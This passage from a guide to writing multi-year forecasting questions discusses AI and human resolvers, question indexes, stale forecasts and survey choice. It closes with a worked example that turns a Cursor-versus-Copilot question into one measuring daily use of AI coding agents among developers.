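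Hall cites several disputes to support the proposal, but an AI judge wouldn't have prevented all of them. In one, traders bet on when a US government shutdown would end, according to a government website. The president signed the funding bill on November 12, but the site didn't change until the 13th, so traders who had picked the 12th lost. An AI following the same rule would have given the same answer. Another dispute was over whether to follow the official result of Venezuela's election or press reports of fraud, and an AI would have had to make that choice too. The proposal is more convincing when the people voting on how to settle a contract might have money on the outcome, as some traders alleged when UMA holders decided whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit.

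Hall admits that models make mistakes, and that someone could plant false stories in the sources a model uses. If a question runs for years, the model may also be retired before the question is settled, because preserving its name on a blockchain doesn't make the company keep it running. At the retirement rates found for AI model versions, only about one in five would still be available after three years. A question writer could avoid this by choosing a model whose files anyone can download, and saving a copy along with the software around it. But an old model would have to rely on search results for three years of events, and traders would have had that long to find ways to fool it.

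### Appointing a judge for 2030

The people and institutions that settle questions can also disappear or be replaced. In 2021, Polymarket left ambiguous markets to its own Markets Integrity Committee, but UMA voters now settle disputes there. FTX collapsed in 2022. If each judge has a 10% chance per year of becoming unavailable, a single judge has a 73% chance of still being able to serve after three years. Naming three judges in order of preference raises the chance that at least one can serve to 98%, provided they don't all depend on the same employer.

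For an AI judge, the alternative to fixing a model is a rule for choosing one when the question comes due. Like a successor clause, the rule has to identify something that doesn't exist yet:

| | Fix a model now | Choose one later by a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters can study its habits | Yes | Only those of earlier models |
| Likely quality in 2030 | Well behind the best models | Close to the best |
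| Main way it can fail | The company retires it | The rule no longer identifies a clear choice |
| Main way to cheat | Practice on the same model | Influence which model the rule selects |

"The best model in 2030" would be a poor rule, because it would start an argument about leaderboards. "The successor to Claude" would have all the problems of a product question, and might put a model in charge of a question about its own maker. For a three-year question, it is better to fix the instructions and some worked examples now, choose the models later, and leave the final decision to a person. For the question about Sorrel, the criteria could say:

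1. Resolver: The platform's staff resolve the question. If the platform has closed, the first available person on the attached list does so. All three people on the list have agreed to serve.
2. AI advice: On February 1, 2030, the resolver gives the criteria and the saved instructions to one model from each of three companies. In each case, this is the model that the company recommends for difficult research. None of the companies may own part of Sorrel's maker.
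3. Test: Each model first answers the ten worked examples saved with the question. If a model gets more than one wrong, the resolver tries another company's model.
4. Answers: The models may answer Yes, No, Annulled or Ambiguous, and must give the evidence for their answer.
5. Decision: If all three models agree, the resolver accepts their answer unless it contains an error, which the resolver must explain publicly. If they disagree, the resolver decides and publishes the reasons.

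Using different companies' models should help catch mistakes that copies of one model would share, as Opus did in the study by Bosse and colleagues. Most of the worked examples should be awkward cases, such as a merger that doubles Sorrel's users overnight, and at least two should call for annulment. The writer should publish the examples when the question opens, so forecasters know how a future judge should treat each case, even if that judge is a person.

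## Using several linked questions and keeping them current

A writer who asks several questions about the same subject can lose one and still have others to use. If each of three questions has a 20% chance of annulment and the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing all three is 0.8%. But the chance of losing at least one is 49%, so the writer should decide in advance what to do about a missing question. These figures don't apply if the questions share a cause of annulment. For example, three questions about Arena's rankings would all fail if Arena closed.

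### An index of overlapping questions

An index combines the forecasts on several questions into one number. Sempere recommends this for vague concepts such as AGI, because several imperfect definitions together capture the idea better than any one of them.

CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, built indexes on its forecasting platform, Foretell. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) start with a scenario three to seven years away, list the nearer-term trends that would lead to it, called predictors, and find metrics for each predictor. In one scenario, "Domestic & Securitized", tensions between the US and China rise while the AI industry declines and relies more on defense money. The metrics for rising tensions were falling trade, fewer visas for highly skilled Chinese people, worse US public opinion of China and more Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace.

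These metrics have different units. To put them on one scale, Page and colleagues compare the crowd's forecast with a projection from past data, then divide the gap by the projection's 95% confidence interval. The crowd expected trade of $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion, so the score was 0.9. The other three metrics scored 1.1, 0.5 and 0, for an average of about 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and airspace a tenth raises the average to about 0.8.

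Page and colleagues did not combine the predictors into a score for each scenario, because they had too few metrics and the extra step would magnify errors. Their figures support this decision. One predictor, growth in remote tech work, rested on a single metric and scored 5.2, while no other predictor scored above 0.6. Suppose someone averaged the five predictors for each scenario, adding those that favored it and subtracting those that counted against it. "Virtually Integrated", a scenario in which tensions ease, would score about 0.9 and "Domestic & Securitized" would score −0.9, even though Page and colleagues had concluded that the scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely. An index therefore needs a limit on how much any one item can contribute.

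Metaculus introduced its own indexes in January 2025. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) describes a scale from −100 to 100 for questions such as how ready the world will be for AGI in 2030. A score near zero could mean that every item is neutral or that strong positive and negative items cancel out, so readers need to see the items as well as the total.

### When an index loses an item

Suppose the textbook publisher interested in Sorrel, the invented tutoring app, wants an index of how much US children will learn from AI. It has three items for December 2029:

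| Item | Weight | Forecast | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorrel has at least 10 million monthly users | 50% | 70% | 35 |
| At least half of US teenagers say in a named survey that they use AI for schoolwork | 30% | 60% | 18 |
| At least a quarter of US school districts pay for an AI tutor | 20% | 30% | 6 |

The index is 59. In 2028 Sorrel closes, and its question is annulled. The publisher could do any of these:

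| Treatment of the missing item | New index | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | 24 | This turns an annulment into a No |
| Divide its weight among the others | 48 | The index drops 11 points although the other forecasts haven't changed |
| Keep its last forecast | 59 | Half of the index can never move again |
| Use a reserve question with a forecast of 80% | 64 | The index rises because the question is different |

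A reserve question, such as whether any AI tutoring app will have 10 million users, is the best choice if the publisher wrote it at the start. Forecasters can then answer both questions while Sorrel, the product in the original question, is still running. This lets readers see how much of the jump in the forecast comes from switching questions.

If there is no reserve, the publisher should divide Sorrel's weight among the remaining items and recalculate the earlier values of the index without Sorrel. The chart will then show 48 both before and after the closure, with no false drop. If the survey item resolves Yes and the school item No, the final index is 60, which should be compared with 48 rather than the original 59.

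The damage was large because a single product had half the weight. With equal weights, the index would have fallen from 53 to 45.

### The same question for successive years

A writer can also repeat one question for several dates, as the LEAP panelists do in their regular surveys. On October 10, 2023, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked Metaculus forecasters *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* of 2024, 2025, 2026 and 2028. The answer was No for 2024 and Yes for 2025. Metaculus annulled the 2026 question and lists the group as resolved on October 21, 2025, so it presumably annulled the 2028 question too.

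That was more than two months before January 1, 2026, so the reason can't have been a dispute over which models were available on that date. More likely, the question's definition of "frontier" no longer worked, because any standard set in 2023 could easily have been out of date by then.

The repeats still saved half the work. If the only question had been about 2028, two years of forecasting would have produced no answer. But all the items had the same basic wording, so one flaw in it could end the rest of the series. Annual repeats protect against a bad date, and an index protects against a bad definition. A writer who can manage both should repeat a small index each year.

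Adding later years gradually also helps. The writer could open questions for the first two years at once, then add one each January, updating the definition only for the new question. Forecasters can't give probabilities for a long series of years on the first day, but an outdated definition affects fewer questions.

Repeated questions need the same cutoff for late data, or the years won't be comparable. One CSET Foretell question used Crunchbase, a database of company funding that people keep adding to after deals happen. It counted only deals entered within 30 days of their announcement, and those had historically made up 80% of new funding. The total was incomplete, but a later question with the same rule would also leave out late entries.

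Forecasts within a set of questions aren't always consistent. Metaculus treats each item in a group as an independent question, and forecasters may answer only some of them. Even if everyone answers every question, the medians may not add up to 100%. Suppose three forecasters split their probability 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60 among three companies, only one of which can win. The median for each company is 30%, for a total of 90%.

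### Near-term questions that would change a long-term forecast

Some questions are useful mainly because their answers help forecast a more distant outcome. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find such questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters.

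Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewers first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100. They then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that probability. They usually asked about three successive dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, which gave each person a simple tree of possible futures. A separate team, rather than the interviewees, wrote the resolution criteria and produced 75 questions.

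Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question to help narrow the list. They then spent around 20 minutes on each of the remaining questions, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

The researchers measured how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction each question would be expected to remove. The calculation uses the same bits of information as for a single threshold. For example, suppose the textbook publisher sees a 30% chance that most US pupils will have an AI tutor by 2040. That leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty. The publisher considers two near-term questions:

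| Near-term event | Chance of the event | Chance for 2040 if it happens | Chance for 2040 if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large trial finds that pupils learn more with AI tutors | 50% | 50% | 10% | 17% |
| A state makes AI tutors compulsory by 2028 | 2% | 90% | 29% | 3% |

The second event would be more dramatic, but it probably won't happen, so the publisher should expect to learn less from asking about it.

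Metaculus forecasters estimated the chance of a frontier open-source model if AI won a coding competition in 2024, and again if it didn't. Both estimates were 20%, so the competition question had no value of this kind, because the group expected to learn nothing about open-source models from the result.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten of the existing questions. These are some of the scores:

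| Question | Origin | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes many deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems keep many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Success in aligning superhuman AI | Platforms | 0.28% |
| A long-running bet on the Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |
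| A language model's success at chess | Platforms | 0.00% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the interview questions were 11 times as informative, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

The comparison favors the new questions because most of them had passed a filter based partly on the judgments of the same eight superforecasters who later scored them, while the researchers chose the platform questions mainly for popularity. Some of the gap may therefore come from the filter. A writer with little money could use a similar filter, since drafting 15 questions and asking a few people for one-minute judgments is much cheaper than holding 24 interviews.

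The sample was also small, so one enthusiastic person could raise a question's average. For every question, at least one person expected to learn little or nothing. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, compared with about 17% for a separate group of 11 experts. Nobody will know whether people change their minds as much as they predicted until the questions start to resolve.

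The experts' answers also show that questions about nearby dates are less informative. Questions for 2050 and later removed 5.9% of the experts' uncertainty on average, while questions for 2030 removed only 0.63%. Near-term questions give quicker feedback, but the writer shouldn't expect a few of them to settle a long-term argument.

### Forecasts left standing after the facts change

A set of good questions can still mislead if forecasters don't update their forecasts. Suppose ten people forecast in 2027 that Sorrel has a 70% chance of reaching 10 million users. A year later its user numbers collapse, and three of them lower their forecasts to 2%. The simple median remains 70%, because the other seven haven't updated theirs. If each new forecast has three times the weight of an old one, the median falls to 2%. Metaculus weights recent forecasts more heavily for this reason.

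*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested whether Metaculus forecasts lag behind the news. If they do, a rise one day should tend to be followed by another. The analysis found some of this pattern on the questions with the most predictions, with a correlation the author guessed was about 0.1. On questions with fewer predictions, movements were more likely to reverse. This suggests only a modest lag on busy questions, but a three-year question can go months without visitors.

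Metaculus first tried mild ways to keep forecasts current. Its *Community Update* explains that people can schedule reminders at regular intervals, when the community forecast shifts, or after a chosen share of the question's life. For a three-year question, a reminder at every 10% would arrive about every three and a half months. *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* describes a button that records an unchanged forecast as new. Reaffirming doesn't affect the forecaster's own score, but it gives their forecast more weight in the combined forecast.

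Metaculus also withdraws old forecasts automatically. Its June 18, 2025 notice of changes to this system drew 70 comments, more than any other news item it listed between February and October of that year.

There are good objections to automatic withdrawal, beginning with its effect on scores. A withdrawn forecast keeps its earlier points but stops earning or losing more. Suppose someone gives an 80% forecast on the first day of a 36-month question that resolves Yes on the last day. If the forecast stands throughout, it earns 68 points. If the platform withdraws it after six months and the forecaster doesn't notice, it earns about 11. The forecaster loses most of the reward for being right because they didn't log in, and someone who was wrong would escape most of the penalty in the same way.

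Withdrawal can also make the combined forecast worse. In Metaculus's example of manual withdrawal, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the community forecast falls from 60% to 50%, and the question then resolves Yes. On a long question, automatic withdrawal could leave only the people who visit most often, who aren't necessarily the best informed.

For a three-year question, withdrawing old forecasts is still reasonable if forecasters get a warning and can renew with one click. The interval before withdrawal should be long, perhaps a year, unless something important happens. However, a forecaster can renew without thinking, which makes an old opinion look fresh. The question writer can give people a reason to reconsider by posting a short note after each major event, such as a merger or a new version of a benchmark.

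### Reissuing a worn-out question

Some questions need replacing even when all their forecasts are up to date, because the answer has become nearly certain or the definition no longer matches what readers care about. As with a flawed question, the writer can open a new version and let the old one resolve as written.

CSET Foretell asked three versions of a question about US job postings that require machine learning skills, covering the third quarter of 2020, the first quarter of 2021 and the second half of 2021. The third version linked to the first two and gave the result for the third quarter of 2020, which was 39,364 postings against a median forecast of 37,271. A newcomer could see from this that the crowd's forecast had been about 5% too low. But the third version covered six months instead of three, so anyone who started from 39,364 without doubling it would have guessed far too low.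 A new version should list what has changed, including the length of the period.

If possible, the old and new versions of a question should be open at the same time for a few weeks. If the old one is at 90% and the new one at 60% on the same day, the 30-point gap comes mostly from the wording, and readers won't mistake it for bad news about the product.

The writer should also save the old text, forecasts and comments outside the platform. When Metaculus turns separate questions into a group, it replaces their pages with one page and moves the comments there. Platforms change too. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's website now hosts CSET Foretell's blog.

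### When another question isn't worth adding

Every extra question takes time to write, forecast and resolve. Four items repeated for three years make 12 questions. A careful forecaster who spends 20 minutes on each needs four hours for the first round, and each later review takes another hour at five minutes per question. Sempere warns that bundles of very similar questions can also be dull to forecast. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that their complex questions may be less fun too, though they hadn't tested this. If forecasters drop out, the set may end up with worse forecasts than one popular question would have had.

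Near-duplicate questions also add less information than more distinct ones. Suppose five questions measure the same concept equally well, each with some error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the five questions removes only 16% of the error variance of a single question. If the correlation is 0.2, averaging all five removes 64%, and averaging just two removes 40%.

A writer with limited money should therefore start with two or three questions that use different sources and could fail for different reasons. For the publisher, one question based on a survey of teenagers and another based on a count of school contracts are more useful than four questions about how many users four tutoring apps have. Annual repeats cost less to add because forecasters can reuse most of their research. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future,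 and reserving the full procedure for subjects important enough to justify its cost.

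## A complete example: drafting and testing a three-year question on AI coding tools

Suppose a university is redesigning its computer science degree for students who will start work around 2030. A lecturer suggests asking forecasters, "Will Cursor have more users than GitHub Copilot at the end of 2029?" Both products help programmers write code and now include agents, which can take a task described in ordinary language, edit the files and run tests themselves. The question is already out of date in December 2026, even though it is short and sounds easy to check.

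### Looking up the two products

Microsoft owns GitHub Copilot. The startup Anysphere created Cursor, but on August 14 Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. On December 1, Ehsan (2026) reported in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that the tool was now called Grok Build. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, adds that SpaceX rebuilt the way the tool's agents work. A resolver in 2029 might therefore have to decide whether Grok Build is still the same product as Cursor.

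The published user figures measure different things. Microsoft's figure of 20 million in 2025 covers everyone who had ever used Copilot, as Windows Report's *GitHub Copilot Hits 20 Million Users as AI Coding Market Heats Up* points out, so it includes people who tried it once and gave up. The 4.7 million in TechSpot's *Satya Nadella argues that Microsoft's AI bet is paying off*, from January 2026, are paying subscribers, so that figure leaves out people who use the free version, even those who use it every day. For Cursor, Contrary Research gives over 1 million daily active users in December 2025.

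Surveys at least ask about both products in the same way. JetBrains, which makes programming software, asks professional developers what they use at work. These figures come from JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) and JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026):

| Tool | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 18% | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | 29% | 21% |
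| Codex (OpenAI) | 3% | 16% |
| Cursor (SpaceX) | 18% | 12% |

The lecturer's question compares the tools in second and fourth place, both of which are losing users.

### Six ways the draft fails

Parallel's *Best practices for question writing* lists six ways a question can fail to capture what its author wanted to know, and the draft fails in all six.

**Ambiguity** means that a term has several meanings. Parallel's examples are "AGI" and "hardcoded knowledge". The ambiguous term in this question is "users", which has a different definition in each of the three published figures.

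**Underspecification** means that the criteria don't cover some possible outcomes. Parallel gives the example of a question about whether speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do, and a journal article finding that it does so only in some domains. Cursor could likewise have more daily users than Copilot but fewer subscribers, or lead in one country and trail in the rest. The draft also doesn't name a source.

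**Spurious resolution** happens when an event fits a question's wording but not its intention. In one of Parallel's examples, a question about nationalizing an AI lab resolves Yes because the US government nationalizes Ford to make cars, and Ford has a self-driving research division. Similarly, if SpaceX gave everyone with a Grok chatbot account access to Grok Build and counted them all as users, the draft question could resolve Yes even if no programmers had switched tools.

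**Trivial pathways** are causes that decide the answer but have little to do with the subject. Parallel once considered asking when an AI would play the video game Angry Birds better than any human. Few people were trying to build one, so the forecast depended on whether a capable team would try, not on how hard the game was. Ehsan writes that developers chose Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about whose AI models it used, and that a rival's decision about model access could determine whether the new brand succeeds. A single contract for model access could decide the draft question, and the university would learn nothing about how programmers work.

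**Failed parameter tuning** means choosing numbers that leave too little uncertainty, such as asking whether the world will invest less than $100 trillion in AI research in a year. The draft's threshold is one Cursor user per Copilot user, but the ratio in the JetBrains figures is about 0.57. If forecasters gave Cursor only a 10% chance of catching up, the answer would provide 0.47 bits of information on average. A threshold closer to 0.57 would probably divide forecasters more evenly.

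A question has **poor incentives** when the forecast with the best expected score differs from what the forecaster believes. Parallel's example is "Will the world end in 2024?", where nobody would be around to collect the reward for a correct Yes. The draft would have a milder version of this problem if a product's closure annulled it. A forecaster might see a 20% chance that Microsoft closes Copilot and a 10% chance that Copilot survives but Cursor overtakes it. They would then believe Cursor has a 30% chance of being ahead, but if closures aren't scored, their best forecast is 10/80, or 12.5%.

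When real money is at stake, people may also try to change the outcome. Gil describes a Polymarket market on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. Someone went on the rapper's live stream, tipped a couple hundred dollars and offered more. A trader could similarly inflate a count of free accounts by opening thousands of them.

### Lessons from 76 AI questions

Parallel also published a free database of 76 questions about AI progress, with detailed resolution criteria, past data and a "robustness" rating for how well each question avoids these failures. Comments from forecasters on Metaculus had improved many of the criteria.

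One question was whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a high school mathematics exam by 2021. On its own, this wording has several of the faults above, but Parallel rated the question's robustness as high because the criteria let it resolve Yes in any of three ways. A credible report could show a model reaching 70% on a set of problems from a 2019 DeepMind paper. An expert council could judge it 95% likely that a competent lab could build such a model if it tried. Or the council could decide, with 95% confidence, that a result on another test was equally impressive.

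The third route suits the question on coding tools because one survey can replace another. The second route does not, because the university wants to know what developers do, not what they could do.

Parallel also used a test from Allan Dafoe's research agenda on AI governance. A good indicator should nearly always be Yes if the important event happens and No if it doesn't. For the university, the important event is that most programmers come to rely on agents. Developers could all adopt Claude Code while Copilot stays ahead of Cursor, and the draft would resolve No even though the event had happened. Cursor could also overtake a shrinking Copilot while most programmers still write their own code, and the draft would wrongly resolve Yes.

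A better question for the university is what share of professional developers will use any AI coding agent daily.

### Choosing a survey

Three surveys from 2026 appear to answer this question. Two are by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. It describes its main yearly survey in *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) and a smaller one in *Agents on a leash* (2026).

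| | JetBrains, May–July | Stack Overflow, main survey | Stack Overflow, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Over 15,000 professional developers | 30,903 responses | 1,100 developers and other workers |
| Use agents daily | 68% | 73% | 37% |
| Percentage of whom? | All professional developers | People who use coding assistants or agents | All respondents |

The 73% looks highest only because it leaves out people who don't use these tools. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) notes that 83% of Stack Overflow's respondents use some AI tool at work. Stack Overflow reports that 66% use coding agents, apparently as a share of those AI users. That makes the 73% equivalent to about 40% of all respondents (0.83 × 0.66 × 0.73), far below the JetBrains figure.

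JetBrains is the better main source because its published figure already covers all professional developers. It also sets quotas by region and weights the answers to represent developers worldwide, while Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list. But JetBrains has its own biases. It sells AI agents, and its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) says that users of its products may have been more likely to respond.

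The JetBrains figure may also depend on what people count as an agent. In January, 74% of developers had adopted some kind of specialized AI coding tool, yet by mid-year 90% were using agents at least weekly. Agents are only one kind of specialized tool, so the second figure would normally be lower. Use was growing quickly, but the surveys may also have defined the tools differently.

The question's criteria should therefore quote the survey. The wording in Stack Overflow's April survey was "Are you using AI agents in your work (development or otherwise)?", and the top answer was "Yes, I use AI agents at work daily". JetBrains' report describes agents only as local or remote cloud agents and doesn't print the survey question, but its raw data for 2025 included all 500-odd questions (JetBrains, 2025). The resolver should save the 2026 questionnaire when it becomes available.

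Stack Overflow's series on the use of AI tools in general shows why question writers need to keep a copy of the survey's wording. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that use rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow used to ask about AI tools "in your development process", but in 2026 it asked about AI tools or agents "in your role at work" and no longer asked whether people were developers by profession. Our World in Data continued its own series by selecting people who create code as a primary part of their job. That is sensible, but some of the change in 2026 may come from the new wording.

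Publication dates and sample sizes also change. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) came out in July with results from over 49,000 people. The 2026 survey didn't open until June 23, its results came out in October, and it received over a third fewer responses. JetBrains' sample also shrank, from 24,534 to just over 15,000, though the two counts may not cover the same groups. If JetBrains' sample kept shrinking at that rate, it would have about 3,400 people in 2029, which would still give a margin of error under two percentage points before allowing for weighting.

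### Setting the range

In 2026, 32% of JetBrains' respondents did not use agents daily. If that share halves every year, 96% will use agents daily in 2029. If it halves only once in those three years, 84% will.

Growth could also stall. Between Stack Overflow's 2025 survey and its April 2026 survey, daily use of agents rose from 14% to 37%, but the share of respondents using no AI-assisted technology also rose, from 14% to 21%. The April sample was small and may have included different kinds of people than the 2025 sample. But if a fifth of developers refuse to use AI, daily use can't go much above 80%.

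A range of 40% to 100% covers all these cases. The lower bound should be open because a new survey method could produce a figure below 40%. The question asks for a number instead of a Yes or No, so it will still be informative if use passes 90% in 2027.

### The final text

> Title: What percentage of professional developers will use AI coding agents at work daily in 2029?
>
> Purpose: To measure daily use of AI agents among people who program for a living, whichever agents they use.
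>
> Background: In a JetBrains survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in May–July 2026, 68% used AI coding agents at work daily and 90% at least weekly.
>
> Range: 40% to 100%, with an open lower bound.
>
> 1. Source: The question resolves to the worldwide percentage that JetBrains publishes from its 2029 Developer Ecosystem Survey. The survey still counts if its name or owner changes. If it doesn't take place, JetBrains' AI Pulse survey replaces it.
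> 2. Professional developers: JetBrains' definition applies. In 2026 it covered people who did some coding in software, data, infrastructure, architecture or testing jobs. People who direct agents instead of writing code count if JetBrains includes them.
> 3. Coding agent: A coding agent is software that can take a programming task in ordinary language, change files and run code over several steps. Autocomplete and chatbots that only suggest code don't count.
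> 4. Changed wording: The resolver accepts a new survey question if it still separates daily users of agents from people who use only autocomplete or chatbots. "Every working day" counts as daily.
> 5. Product changes: Renaming, selling, merging or closing any product has no effect on the question. Agents built into other products count.
> 6. Fallback: If JetBrains publishes no acceptable figure by June 30, 2030, the resolver uses Stack Overflow's 2029 survey. Among all respondents who code as a main part of their job, the resolver finds the share who don't use agents daily. The resolver multiplies this by JetBrains' share of people who didn't use agents daily in the last year that both surveys covered, divides by Stack Overflow's share for that year, and subtracts the result from 100%.
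> 7. Last resort: If rule 6 gives no figure, the question resolves to JetBrains' figure for 2028. If there is none, it resolves as Ambiguous.
> 8. Dates: Forecasting opens on January 4, 2027. It closes at 11:59 p.m. UTC on July 31, 2029, or when JetBrains publishes its figure, whichever is earlier. The expected resolution date is October 31, 2029, and the latest is July 31, 2030.
> 9. Resolver: The platform's staff resolve the question. If the platform has closed, the first available person on the attached list does so. Everyone on the list has agreed to serve.
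> 10. Records: Each year, the resolver saves both surveys' reports, questionnaires and raw data, and posts links under the question.

The calculation in rule 6 is needed because the two surveys give different levels. Switching from one to the other without it could lower the answer by more than 20 points.

### Six invented futures

Like the Tamarack clause, this text needs testing against invented events. In the third and fourth cases below, suppose that daily use in 2028 was 84% according to JetBrains and 68% according to Stack Overflow. The non-daily shares were then 16% and 32%, so the resolver multiplies Stack Overflow's 2029 non-daily share by 0.5.

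| Invented future | What the resolver does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rename: Microsoft gives Copilot a new name in 2028, and JetBrains reports 88% daily use of agents in 2029 | Ignores the new name | 88% |
| Merger: SpaceX buys Copilot and combines it with Grok Build, and JetBrains reports 86% | Ignores the merger | 86% |
| Survey ended: JetBrains stops its surveys after 2028, and Stack Overflow's 2029 data show 76% daily use | Halves Stack Overflow's 24% of non-daily users | 88% |
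| Survey reworded: JetBrains asks only about "AI tools", including chatbots, and reports 97%; Stack Overflow's figure is 76% | Rejects the 97% under rule 4 and uses the fallback | 88% |
| Agents in every editor: they fix bugs in the background, many people don't notice, and JetBrains reports 79% | Accepts the survey figure | 79% |
| Near-universal use: JetBrains reports 97% in 2028, then both surveys drop the question | Uses the 2028 figure | 97% |

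The first two events would have ruined the original draft. After the merger, there would have been only one product and nothing to compare.

The fifth answer is the least satisfactory. If 20% of developers use background agents every day without realizing it, the true figure could be 99%. Usage logs might correct this, but the companies that make the editors have those logs and could define "use" however they liked. The university might prefer the survey figure, since students need less training for an agent they don't notice. The fine print should state that the question measures reported use.

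Rule 7 is there for the last case. Without it, the question would resolve as Ambiguous if agents became so common that nobody asked about them anymore, and forecasters would have no reason to allow for that outcome. A figure from 2028 is slightly old, but using it is better than leaving out the futures in which agents were most successful.

### The companion question

The rewritten question no longer shows which company will win, which matters if the university plans to buy licenses or teach one tool. A second question can cover this:

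> Which AI coding tool will the largest share of professional developers use at work, according to JetBrains' 2029 Developer Ecosystem Survey?
>
> The options are Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Codex, Grok Build (formerly Cursor), or another tool.
>
> A renamed tool still counts as the same option. If two listed tools merge, the combined product counts as whichever tool had more users in JetBrains' last survey before the merger. If two tools tie, the one that more developers call their main tool wins. If JetBrains publishes no such figures by June 30, 2030, the question is annulled.

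This question is much more likely to become outdated. The share of developers using Claude Code rose from roughly 3% in the spring of 2025 to 39% a year later, so the leading tool in 2029 may not exist yet, and forecasters should take the answer "another tool" seriously. Annulling this question is safer than switching to another survey because the leading tool can differ between surveys. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 61% of respondents to the question on code assistants had used Copilot and 51% had used Claude Code, but in its later main survey Claude Code led by 66% to 59%.

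The companion also measures the popularity of tools, not of the AI models inside them. A developer who uses one of Anthropic's models through Copilot counts as a Copilot user. This suits a university choosing which tool to teach, but an investor who wants to know which AI company earns the most from programmers would need a question about revenue.
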